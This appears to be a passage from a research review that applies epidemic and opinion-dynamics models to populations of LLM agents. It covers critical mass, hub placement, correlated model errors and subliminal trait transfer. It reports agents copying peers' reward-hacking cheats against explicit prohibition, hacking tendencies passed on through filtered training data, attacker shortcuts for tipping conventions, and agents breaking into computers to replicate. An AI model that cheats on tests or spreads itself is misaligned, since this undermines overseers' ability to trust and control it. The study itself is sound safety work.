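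The comparison suggests that many agents would adopt after a single friend had, which in practice looks like simple contagion. But it doesn't show whether agents follow simple or complex contagion, because the method assumes that the value of support from friends rises linearly up to a threshold.

### Why a cheat and a forecast spread differently

The two main studies disagree about how many adopting peers it takes for an agent to adopt a behaviour. In one, a single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%. In the other, agents adopted a forecast they couldn't check only after between two and ten peers had endorsed it. The cheat spread somewhat further on random networks, and the forecast spread further on clustered ones. Because the studies differ in task, model and prompt, other evidence is needed to help tell which difference explains the disagreement.

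The task probably has the most influence on how many adopting peers it takes. An agent can run a cheat against the visible tests and see it pass, so a second example adds little. It can't check tomorrow's temperature, so the number of endorsers is almost its only evidence. Being able to check can't be the whole explanation, because an opinion about guns can't be tested either, and one contact sharing that post was often enough. How close the agent already is to adopting seems to matter too. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 44% of the time before it saw any example, and the most plausible forecasts needed the fewest endorsers.

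Differences between models clearly affect how easily agents adopt, but small models don't always need reinforcement. An accepted cheat also raised cheating in Vaid's two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, although Vaid didn't vary the number of cheats for them. The ranking of models by susceptibility isn't stable. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues showed agents three, five or ten submissions from a teammate trained to cheat. Some models copied about as often with three as with ten, and others copied much more as the number grew. Claude Opus 4.7 was among the most susceptible and GPT-5.5 hardly ever copied, so Opus 5.5's perfect record in Vaid's experiments is weak evidence about Claude models in general.

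Prompt wording alone can change how many adopting peers an agent needs. Banerjee and Moghaddas's agents needed several endorsers under the standard persona but only one under a credulous persona. Vaid's instructions gave no advice about following peers and explicitly prohibited the cheat, so the copying is harder to attribute to the prompt. The sentence about acceptance raised the starting rate, but a single cheat still had a large effect without it. A direct test would give the same agents the same instructions, present both a working cheat and an uncheckable claim, and vary the number of peers adopting each.

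The number of peers required also determines what a reproduction number can predict. Hu and colleagues derive one for agents that each see *k* passing submissions from the previous agent in a chain:

R = kθ₁ / u₀

θ₁ is the chance that an agent cheats when exactly one of the *k* submissions is a cheat, and u₀ is the chance that it passes without cheating when none is. If *k* = 5, θ₁ = 0.1 and u₀ = 0.4, R is 1.25 and a small share of cheats grows. Raising u₀ to 0.8 halves R, because more honest work dilutes the cheats. Only the response to a single cheat appears in the formula, since an agent rarely sees two while cheats are rare.

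When agents adopt a behaviour only after several peers have, θ₁ and R are both close to zero. Hu and colleagues point out that a behaviour with R below 1 can still grow if it starts from a larger share of the population. For example, about 12% of agents believed the 36°C forecast from the beginning. A test that started with only one believer would have shown almost no spread.

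## Population simulations: fitted epidemic curves and critical mass

Adoption curves describe single agents. To study a whole population, researchers simulate many agents and record how many show the behaviour over time. Some then fit the SI, SIS or SIR equations to these counts.

### News sharing and the SI model

Tian, Mohler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents*, simulated the sharing of news about protests and violence in the Philippines. They linked 128 agents at random so that each had five neighbours, and gave each agent one of 32 personality profiles. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, decided whether each agent shared the news. The profiles fell into two groups, one that agreed to share about 5% of the time and another about 82%.

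Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the shares of the population that belong to each group and have not yet shared the news, and *i* the share that has. The fitted equations are

ds₁/dt = −5τ₁s₁i
ds₂/dt = −5τ₂s₂i

This is the SI model with a separate transmission rate τ for each of the two groups. Fitting only these two rates typically brought the model's curve within about 2 percentage points of the simulated one.

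The design of the simulation favoured this model. Agents that had shared the news could never stop, so recovery was impossible. An agent received a separate prompt for each neighbour that had shared, so each additional neighbour gave it another independent chance to share. The simulation therefore could not have produced complex contagion, regardless of how GPT-3.5 responds to several peers at once.

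The fitted rates don't match the agents' own decisions. If one unit of time is one step of the simulation, the fitted τ₂ of 0.285 means that one sharing neighbour persuades an agent in the willing group with probability 1 − e^(−0.285), or 25% per step. Those agents said yes 82% of the time when asked directly. For the reluctant group, the corresponding figures are 1.3% and 5%. The equations assume random mixing, but on the network many of a sharer's neighbours have already shared. The simulation also stopped asking agents that had nobody left to tell. Both effects probably lowered the fitted rates.

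Tian and colleagues also predicted the curve from individual decisions. Their typical error was 4 percentage points with a separate rate for each of the 32 profiles and 14 points with one rate for each of the two groups. Two rates can therefore fit the curve, but they are not enough to predict it accurately from individual decisions.

### Alarm in a crowd

*How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, 2026) simulated 24 agents leaving a building for a safe area, with one of them in a panic at the start. About every three seconds, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read a description of what an agent could see and hear and updated the agent's mood. An agent counted as alarmed while its mood was unpleasant and agitated. No written rule passed emotions between agents, so this is a fairer test of the epidemic equations than the news simulation.

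Averaged over 20 runs, the alarmed share rose from 5% to 47% within 20 seconds, then settled at 22% once the agents were in the safe area. SIS fitted this curve with a typical error of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 12.8 for SIR, in which the infected share must eventually fall to zero. It makes sense that SIS fitted better, because nothing made agents immune after they calmed down.

But SIS can't produce this curve either. With constant rates, an infected share that starts below its steady level climbs towards it without overshooting, so no choice of β and γ gives a peak of 47% followed by a plateau of 22%. Reaching safety probably changed the rates. The plateau is also an average of runs that ended anywhere between 0% and 76%.

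Durupinar tested for a critical mass by replacing the infection term βi(1 − i) with βi^h(1 − i). An exponent *h* above 1 would mean that alarm spreads disproportionately faster when more agents are alarmed. The best fit had *h* close to 1, as in simple contagion, but this is weak evidence against a critical mass when the model misses the main feature of the curve.

Some of the alarm may have come from the agents knowing that they were evacuating, rather than from contagion. When no agent started in a panic, 30% of mood readings still counted as alarmed in a crowd with calm personalities, and 83% in a more anxious crowd. In a shorter version of the evacuation, having alarmed neighbours did not predict an agent's next change in mood after Durupinar controlled for differences between runs and the general trend over time.

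A separate experiment gives much better evidence of contagion. Agents standing in a long line, with a few panicked ones at one end, were alarmed 60% of the time when they could perceive one another's expressions and 9% of the time when they couldn't.

### When a good fit is evidence of mechanism

Many processes produce a curve that rises steeply and then levels off, so fitting one is weak evidence of what caused it. The evidence is stronger if researchers measured the rates separately from the curve, as in the predictions from individual decisions to share news, or if a rival model with as many adjustable rates fits clearly worse. Researchers can test a model better by changing the contacts between agents and checking whether the spread changes as the model predicts. This is why blocking perception was more informative than fitting either curve.

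*When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* can't test an epidemic model in any of these ways, because it uses SI or SIR rules to generate the spread. In its simulated financial crisis, which had 104 agents, one extremist moved the other agents' answers by 2.79 points on a seven-point scale, and ten extremists moved them by 2.76. The similarity may come from the SI rule, under which a narrative eventually reaches everyone on a connected network whether it starts from one source or ten. The result therefore doesn't show that agents are so suggestible that one extremist is enough.

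The agents' answers contain some information about recovery. In a simulated election, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had moved 2.46 points towards the extremists after one round but were 0.74 points from their starting position after five rounds. They still counted as infected under the SI rule. Agents running on the three other models moved by 2.7 to 2.8 points and stayed there.

### The naming game

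In an epidemic model, only infected members spread their condition. But when agents use competing conventions, such as two ways of writing dates, each group can convert members of the other. A model of conventions therefore has to predict which one prevails and how stable it is.

Researchers study this with the naming game. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the software repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five interactions. Its prompt contains an instruction to maximize its own points and no mention of the wider population. Even so, nearly all populations end up using a single word.

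Running a language model for every choice would take too much computation in large populations. But an agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five interactions has only 1,365 possible memory states. Flint and colleagues obtained the model's probability of choosing each word in each state and stored these probabilities in a table, called a policy. Simulated agents then used the table to choose their words. The results closely matched those of simulations that ran the model directly.

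### Small groups depend on luck

Flint and colleagues compared what single agents prefer with what groups settle on, using eleven word pairs and four models. Interaction could strengthen or reverse an existing preference, or create one where agents had none. For example, Llama 3.1 agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

The outcome became more predictable as groups grew. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. Whichever word gets ahead early usually wins in a small group, but chance matters less in a large one, where even a slight tendency in how agents respond to their memories decides the result. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

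A trial with a handful of agents can therefore fail to predict where a large population will end up, and can also suggest agreement where there would be none. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between "old" and "young", or between "less" and "more", reached consensus in small groups but never in large well-mixed ones. For "less" and "more", large groups don't reach consensus because both states of full agreement are unstable in the equations for an infinitely large population, so the population moves away from either.

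### Critical mass

To measure critical mass, researchers let a population settle on one word and then add committed agents that always use the other. A simple model shows how a minority can win. Suppose an agent switches words after meeting the other word twice in a row. Let *n* be the share of all agents using the new word, *p* the share committed to it, and *a* and *b* the rates that govern switching to the new word and back. Then

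dn/dt = an²(1 − n) − b(1 − n)²(n − p)

The first term contains n² because both partners must have used the new word. In the second term, only n − p agents can switch back. The new word takes over if dn/dt stays positive from n = p until full adoption. When *a* and *b* are equal, *p* must be above 17% for this to happen. When *a* is three times *b*, 7% is enough, but changing the population back would take 33%.

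If a single meeting were enough to make an agent switch and the two rates were equal, any committed minority would eventually win. The threshold appears because agents need reinforcement before they switch, and in the naming game, their five-interaction memory makes that reinforcement possible.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier measurements of critical mass in AI populations ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the language model. Experiments with people gave 25%, and theoretical models give 10% to 40%.

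The choice of words can matter as much as the choice of model. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured critical mass for every ordered pair of eight words for emotions. With a DeepSeek model, 3% of agents had to be committed to a new word for it to replace the old one, but reversing the change took more than 63%. For another pair, the population abandoned one word without any committed agents, and no number of them could bring it back. Critical mass also changed with population size before levelling off in large populations.

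An attacker can sometimes use these differences to get round a high threshold. If replacing convention A with B directly would take a majority, moving the population from A to C and then from C to B may take fewer committed agents. Fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate word needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct change. Such shortcuts were rarer than if the same thresholds had been assigned to word pairs at random. However, an attacker needs only one shortcut, and testing only the direct change wouldn't reveal it.

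### Hubs in agent networks

These measurements came from well-mixed populations, where any agent can meet any other. Passaro and colleagues used the stored policies to compare a fully connected population with three sparser networks. In the first, every agent had four neighbours. In the second, agents had nearly the same number of neighbours, 4.8 on average. In the third, agents had 8.6 neighbours on average, but hubs had up to 100. They simulated up to 100,000 agents to study how conventions form, and 10,000 to measure the critical mass, which they defined as the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half of runs.

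The table gives the median critical mass over four models, eleven word pairs and both directions of change.

| Position of committed agents | Nearly even network | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected nodes | 6% | 3% |
| Random nodes | 13% | 16% |
| Least-connected nodes | 15% | 35% |

The three figures for the hub network correspond to nearly the same share of contacts. Each interaction in the main simulations used a randomly chosen link, so agents interacted in proportion to their number of links. The best-connected 2.5% of agents had 55 links each on average and held 16% of all link ends. The least-connected 35% had slightly more than four links each and held about 17%, while a random 16% of agents hold 16%. The medians therefore suggest that a convention is overturned when about one contact in six is with a committed agent, regardless of where those agents are in the network.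 The match is rough because the medians combine very different models and words.

Hubs matter even more in percolation theory, because a hub's links make it more likely to catch a behaviour and also let it pass the behaviour to more agents. A committed agent has the behaviour from the start, so its links only affect how many agents it can pass the behaviour to.

### Why well-mixed tests can overstate robustness

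A well-mixed (fully connected) population has no hubs, so tests on one can't show that 3% of agents may be enough to overturn a convention when they are placed at hubs. For most of the models, the well-mixed estimate was also too high for networks where committed agents were placed at random. With Phi-4, committed agents had to make up 29% of the well-mixed population to overturn its preferred word, but only 13% of the network in which each agent had four neighbours. With GPT-4o, the figures were 17% and 12%.

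The likely reason is that committed agents are unevenly spread among small neighbourhoods. If 12% of agents are committed and everyone has four neighbours, about 7% of agents have at least two committed neighbours, so they hear the new word in at least half of their interactions. These agents can switch early and help convert others. This only works if neighbours stay the same. According to Passaro and colleagues' theory, if the links change before every interaction, the four-neighbour network behaves just like a fully connected one.

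Fixed neighbourhoods can also protect the old convention. With Llama 3.1, overturning the preferred word took 24% of agents in the fully connected population and 31% in the four-neighbour network. The four networks followed the expected order, from the four-neighbour network as the easiest to tip to the fully connected one as the hardest, in only five of the eight combinations of model and direction. Large Llama populations never agreed on "old" or "young" when well mixed, but fixed neighbours allowed them to. This effect vanished when the researchers kept reshuffling the links.

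All four policies come from models released in 2024 or early 2025, and newer models may respond differently. The agents were anonymous to one another and remembered only five interactions, so they couldn't tell that a particular partner never changed its word. In example games from *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, agents that knew their opponents' identities wrote notes about which ones had betrayed them. Agents that can recognize a stubborn partner may be harder to tip.

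### Agreement when agents see everyone's opinion

In the naming game, an agent deals with one partner at a time. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied agents that see what everyone else in the group has chosen. Let *m* be the share that supports opinion A minus the share that supports B, so that m = 0 is an even split and m = 1 is agreement on A. If neither option has an advantage, an agent chooses A with probability

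P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here β is not an infection rate but the majority force, which measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Agents that reconsider have an average opinion of 2P − 1 = tanh(βm), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. When the majority is slim, this average is close to βm, so the majority grows if β is above 1 and fades if β is below 1, much as an outbreak grows or fades depending on whether R0 is above or below 1.

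De Marzo and colleagues found that β falls as groups grow, so groups beyond a critical size practically never agree. The critical size rises exponentially with a model's language ability, and for the most advanced models in the study it exceeded the typical size of informal human groups.

The limit may come from agents' difficulty reading long lists. When *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurement, agents recognized a 75% majority at every group size tested, but they got worse at detecting a slim majority as the list grew. If so, giving agents a count instead of a list might let much larger groups agree.

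Larger groups also did worse in a harder task. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) had agents try to agree on a number by exchanging messages with the whole group. They often failed even when no agent was trying to sabotage the process, usually because they stalled or ran out of time. This is compatible with the naming-game results, where larger groups were more predictable, because each agent in that game deals with only one partner at a time, whatever the group's size.

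### Conformity that outlasts its cause

Most opinions are not evenly matched, because a model usually leans towards one side. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added this bias, *h*, to the formula:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

They estimated β and *h* for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions by showing agents different majorities. The settled opinion of a large group must satisfy m = tanh[β(m + h)]. When β is above 1 and the bias is small, this equation has two stable solutions, so a group can remain stuck on the opinion that its members lean against. The largest bias that allows this is

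h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2, h_c is about 0.27. An agent with that much bias would choose its preferred opinion about 74% of the time if it saw an even split, yet a group of such agents could keep a majority for the other opinion.

To test the prediction, De Marzo and colleagues started groups of 50 agents with 95% holding the opinion the model leaned against. The boundary h_c correctly separated the cases where groups kept that opinion from those where they returned to the one the model favoured. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell on the side where groups can get stuck, compared with about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

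Temporary pressure can push a group into such a state. Adding 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones running on Gemma moved the group from supporting gender self-identification to supporting classification by biological sex. The ordinary agents kept the new position after the stubborn ones left. Gemma's bias on renewable energy was too strong, so even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect.

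The same theory predicts how many stubborn agents it takes to tip a group. For β = 2 and no bias, it takes about 19 for every 100 ordinary agents. In some of the cases studied, fewer than 10% were enough. The predicted tipping points closely followed the observed ones across models and opinions.

This is better evidence of mechanism than a fitted epidemic curve, because β and *h* came from individual answers, not the group's behaviour. However, the individual tests and the simulations used the same prompt, which listed other agents' opinions and told the agent to reply with one. The agents couldn't argue, look anything up or remember their own previous opinion. The results show that the theory correctly predicts the group's behaviour from such replies, but agents with other sources of information may conform less.

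The lasting effect of past pressure may also look larger than it is. When the researchers gradually changed the number of stubborn agents, they allowed only 50 updates at each level before measuring the group, an average of one per ordinary agent, so some groups may not have had time to change.

De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the opinion its model is biased against. By this definition, a group of agents that prefer cats would be misaligned if it settled on dogs. The bias against a harmful position would probably be stronger, and if it exceeded h_c, the group would return to its original position once the pressure ended.

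## Shared weights: correlated susceptibility and spread through training data

Standard epidemic models assume that each member's susceptibility is independent of the others'. This assumption fails for language model agents because thousands of them can run on the same weights, and a text that persuades one copy will probably persuade most of the others. Traits can also enter the weights during training, before any of the model's agents have encountered an infected agent.

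### Copies of one model fail together

Suppose each infected agent meets five others and the average contagious text infects 18% of the agents it reaches, so that R0 is 0.9. If every text has an 18% chance of infecting every agent, outbreaks stay small. But if one text in five infects copies of the model 90% of the time and the rest never do, most texts don't spread, while those that do have an R0 of 4.5. Differences between agents average out in a large population, but differences between texts don't, because all the copies are equally susceptible to a given text. Something like this happened with Vaid's two programming problems, where cheating spread on one and never appeared on the other.

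Running agents on several models should help if the models have different weaknesses. The best measurements of this concern ordinary mistakes, not contagious texts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Some agreement above chance is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but the differences between pairs of models are informative. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that diversity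 may shrink as models improve.

Voting among models also corrects fewer errors when the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the models was right.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

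P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Simple detectors extracted judgements from the internal activity of 15 open models. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of detector, that share rose slightly. The gain is small because errors with a correlation of 0.26 are still far from independent. Under the formula, two models that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 9.8% at a correlation of 0.36, 8.2% at 0.26, and 4% if their errors were independent.

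At a correlation of 0.26, a false claim that fools the first model fools the second 41% of the time, about twice the rate for an arbitrary false claim. If contagious texts behave like false claims, a text that has already spread among agents on one model would be more likely to infect agents on a second model than the second model's average susceptibility suggests.

### The next-generation matrix

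Epidemiologists handle populations of several types with a next-generation matrix. Its entry K_ij is the average number of agents of type *i* that one infected agent of type *j* infects while everyone else is susceptible. If each infected agent meets *c* others at random, then

K_ij = c · f_i · T_ij

where f_i is the share of agents that are of type *i*, and T_ij is the chance that an infected agent of type *j* infects an agent of type *i* when they meet. R0 is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. This is the factor by which infections multiply in each generation, once the mix of types among new cases has settled.

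Take a population that runs on two models, A and B. Each infected agent meets five others. Agents on A catch the behaviour in half of these meetings and agents on B never do. If *f* is the share of agents on A, an infected agent infects 5 × f × 0.5 others, all of them on A, so

R0 = 2.5f

A large outbreak can occur only if *f* is above 0.4. At *f* = 0.6, R0 is 1.5, and an outbreak that takes off reaches 58% of the agents on A, which is 35% of the population. At *f* = 0.3, R0 is 0.75, and an outbreak that starts from one agent on A reaches four agents on average.

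Now suppose the developer of B releases an update that makes it as susceptible as A. The matrix becomes

| | From an agent on A | From an agent on B |
|---|---|---|
| New infections on A | 2.5f | 2.5f |
| New infections on B | 2.5(1 − f) | 2.5(1 − f) |

Its largest eigenvalue is 2.5 for any value of *f*. In the population with f = 0.3, R0 jumps from 0.75 to 2.5 on the day of the update, although the agents' contacts have not changed, and an outbreak that takes off now reaches 89% of agents. An operator who had watched the population for months before the update would have seen only small clusters. Human populations rarely lose their immunity all at once. Conversely, one update to A could end the outbreak everywhere.

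The condition f > 0.4 assumes random mixing. If agents on A make up 30% of the population but each has four of its five contacts with other agents on A, each infects 4 × 0.5 = 2 others and the outbreak grows. The number of models in a population is therefore of little use for judging its protection without knowing which agents talk to which.

### When mixing models could make things worse

The example also assumes that the source of an infection doesn't matter. Suppose instead that two models have equal shares of the population, and that T is T_w between copies of the same model and T_b between different models. Then

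R0 = c(T_w + T_b)/2

compared with cT_w if everyone ran on one of them. Mixing lowers R0 only if the behaviour passes less easily between models than within one. With five contacts, T_w = 0.15 and T_b = 0.6, R0 is 0.75 in either single-model population and almost 1.9 in the mixed one. This isn't far-fetched, because Das and colleagues found that one model followed a harmful goal in another model's notes more often than in its own.

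*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) argues that preferences do spread more strongly in mixed networks. Three agents each had a set of weights over five reasoning strategies, such as working step by step or citing evidence. These weights were stored in the surrounding software, not inside a model. An agent answered each task twice with different strategies, another agent picked the better answer, and the software raised the winning strategy's weight by 8% and cut the loser's by 4%. Liu measured how far 20 rounds shifted the strategies of the agent under evaluation. Liu put the results into a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is meant to show whether preferences cascade, and compares this matrix to the next-generation matrix.

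In the like-for-like comparison, the eigenvalue was higher when all three agents ran on DeepSeek (1.39) than when they ran on GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.30). The claim of stronger spread between different models relies instead on figures from an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o evaluated DeepSeek. Both eigenvalues exceed 1, but Liu set every diagonal entry of the matrix to 1, which guarantees this result if the agents influence one another at all. Without the diagonal, as in a true next-generation matrix, the eigenvalues are 0.39 and 0.30, well below the threshold of 1.

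A control experiment replaced the evaluators with coin flips, and strategies still shifted by 0.169 on average on Liu's scale, compared with 0.149 for real evaluators in the mixed network. Most of the measured "contagion" could therefore be random drift. The three companies' models also started with nearly identical strategy preferences, so the mixed network barely tested the effect of diversity.

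This study leaves only a narrow case for diversity. Adding a model that is immune to a behaviour lowers R0 in proportion to its share of contacts, as the very different infection rates of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the chain experiments suggest. Adding a model merely because another company made it helps much less, and may not help at all against an attacker who tests a text on every popular model before releasing it. An operator needs an estimate of T for each ordered pair of models, and that estimate goes out of date whenever a developer updates either model.

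### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated subliminal learning, the transfer of traits through apparently unrelated training data, in 2025. The basic experiment, which Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe and repeat, has four steps:

1. Give a "teacher" model a system prompt saying that it loves owls, and ask it to continue short lists of random numbers.
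2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. Train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the system prompt.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

A student model often names the animal its teacher prefers. In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, a student trained on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats named the cat 87% of the time. In Cloud and colleagues' number experiments, the filter removed 23–38% of the data, but the student still acquired the trait.

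Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this can happen. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step of imitation on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the loss on which the teacher was trained. The core of the argument, for a squared-error loss, is short. Let *d* be the small change that one step of training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. On the imitation data, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. A gradient step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is therefore a positive multiple of

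d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0

Since a small step along *d* lowers the teacher's loss, the student's step either lowers that loss too or, to a first approximation, leaves it unchanged. The argument holds whatever the data is about, but it requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, which is why the same J appears twice. With different starting weights there would be two different matrices, and the overlap could have either sign.

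The theorem covers only one small training step and doesn't give the size of the effect. It also assumes that training changed the teacher's weights, so it doesn't apply to a teacher that was only given a system prompt. In an experiment in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), adding the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights made transfer substantially stronger, which supports the idea that the signal depends on accidental features of the weights.

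Later results mostly contradict the claim that LoRA, the training method mentioned earlier, causes the effect. LoRA restricts each change to the weights to a small number of directions, called its rank. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* had reported that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished with full training, which can change all the weights. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that transfer instead weakened as rank rose. Full training gave only 3% in the cat experiment, but using more unique examples and penalising large changes to the weights also strengthened transfer. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, then obtained transfer in a small model with full training. LoRA therefore makes the effect easier to produce but isn't necessary. Feng and colleagues report each set-up at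 its most favourable learning rate, so their figures probably overstate transfer in a typical training run.

More worrying traits than a love of owls can pass this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher's internal activity so that the teacher always tried to hack a chess game it could not win otherwise. Students trained on its number lists tried to hack in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model and at most 7% for students of control teachers. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens at each position, which carry more information than the numbers alone. Developers may use such probabilities when training a small model to imitate a larger one, but text collected from the web doesn't include them.

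### Transfer between different models

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the owl preference did not pass between models with different bases, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found that preferences for three animals did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

Tang and colleagues looked for smaller effects in Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models. Some models in these families differ only in their random starting weights or in the order of their training data. For each kind of pair, the team counted the runs in which the student favoured the target animal more than any control student did.

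| Teacher and student (number lists) | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 2 points |
| Both different | 19% | 1 point |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer thus does not strictly require a shared starting point, but it is far weaker without one. In Pythia, part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. Lists that matched only these frequencies, with the order randomized, kept 40–92% of the effect in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo.

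Transfer between different models was much easier when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities. A preference for bears then passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs of identical models had no consistent advantage. But those probabilities include one for the word "bear", even where the text never mentions animals. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the calculation in a related test, almost nothing passed from one Pythia model to a larger one. Much of this transfer between models may therefore be ordinary learning from a signal that filtering the text doesn't remove.

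### Why this resembles inheritance

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training step ten times. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same Qwen model, trained only on number lists from the generation before. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. That rate fell to 56% in the first generation and 21% in the tenth, a loss of about 10% per generation after the first step. The untouched base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Two of the three chains were picked because an unusually large share of the teachers' data passed the filter, so the owl mentions might fade sooner in other chains.

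This is a kind of descent, in which a new model receives the trait from a parent model, usually a closely related one, when a developer makes it. Its agents don't get the trait through contact with one another, and wiping their contexts and files doesn't remove it. An epidemic curve for such a trait would mostly show how quickly customers adopted the new model. If each of Vo's generations ran ten times as many agents as the last, the number of owl-loving agents would keep growing even as the trait faded.

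Two quantities take the place of β: the number of later models that developers train on a given model's output, and how much of the trait survives each training step. Filtering the trait out of the training data is a poor way to reduce how much survives. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that unsafe behaviours passed through filtered records of agents' work, but did not identify what carried them. The selection of records left after filtering may itself be informative. Training the student from a different base model than the teacher's looks more promising, at least when the student learns from text alone.

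The trait can also be hard to see in a model's answers. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but a detector reading their internal activity still found the trait on every question. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* similarly reports a student that named the wolf 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training but 13% without it, close to the original model's 9%. A test for infection that uses a different system prompt from the agents' own could therefore miss a trait that they all show in use.

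Inheritance and contagion can also combine. An inherited tendency to cheat would lead many agents to start cheating independently at the same time, and agents could then copy one another. Someone who saw only the resulting curve might attribute all the cheating to contagion.

### When agents are copied, reset and retired

The basic models also fix the size of the population. Operators can lower R0 without changing that size by regularly replacing some agents with clean ones, which ends infections sooner, much as fact-checking ends a rumour sooner.

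The result depends on the replacements being clean. If each new agent is a copy of a randomly chosen running one, files included, replacement leaves the infected share unchanged on average. If operators prefer to copy the agents with the best test scores, and cheating raises scores, the infected share can grow without any contact between agents. Even clean replacements may not help when the behaviour is stored in a shared record. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) describes agents that ran for about an hour and remembered nothing, yet maintained conventions on a public wiki because newcomers copied what they found there.

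Agents might also change the population's size themselves, for instance by breaking into computers and starting more agents. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model this with equations from ecology. Let N be the number of agents, *q* the chance that one agent's attempt to add others succeeds, κ the average number it adds when it does, and μ the share of agents lost in the time an attempt takes. Measuring time in attempts, and with every agent working alone,

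dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

An agent lasts 1/μ attempts on average, so it adds κq/μ others in its lifetime. This reproduction number doesn't depend on N, so a group of ten agents and a group of ten thousand either both grow or both decline.

Collaboration changes this. Crawley and Tanaka replace *q* with the chance p(N) that a joint attempt by all N agents succeeds, and assume that a success adds κN agents. If the chance was p₀ in a test with N₀ agents, they take

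p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−g)

where *g* measures how much extra agents help. Growth now requires p(N) to exceed μ/κ, which happens above a critical population size:

N_crit = N₀[(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/g)

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the population needs a 20% success rate to grow, and *g* is 0.035. With 16 agents, the reproduction number is 0.5, so the population dies out. With about 463 agents it reaches 1, although no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this kind of threshold, below which a population shrinks, a strong Allee effect. It resembles the critical mass needed to overturn a convention, but it depends on the total number of agents rather than their share of a population.

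The critical size is highly sensitive to *g*. Doubling *g* to 0.07 lowers the critical size to 86, and halving *g* raises it to about 13,400. A laboratory would therefore need very precise measurements on small groups to predict the behaviour of large ones.

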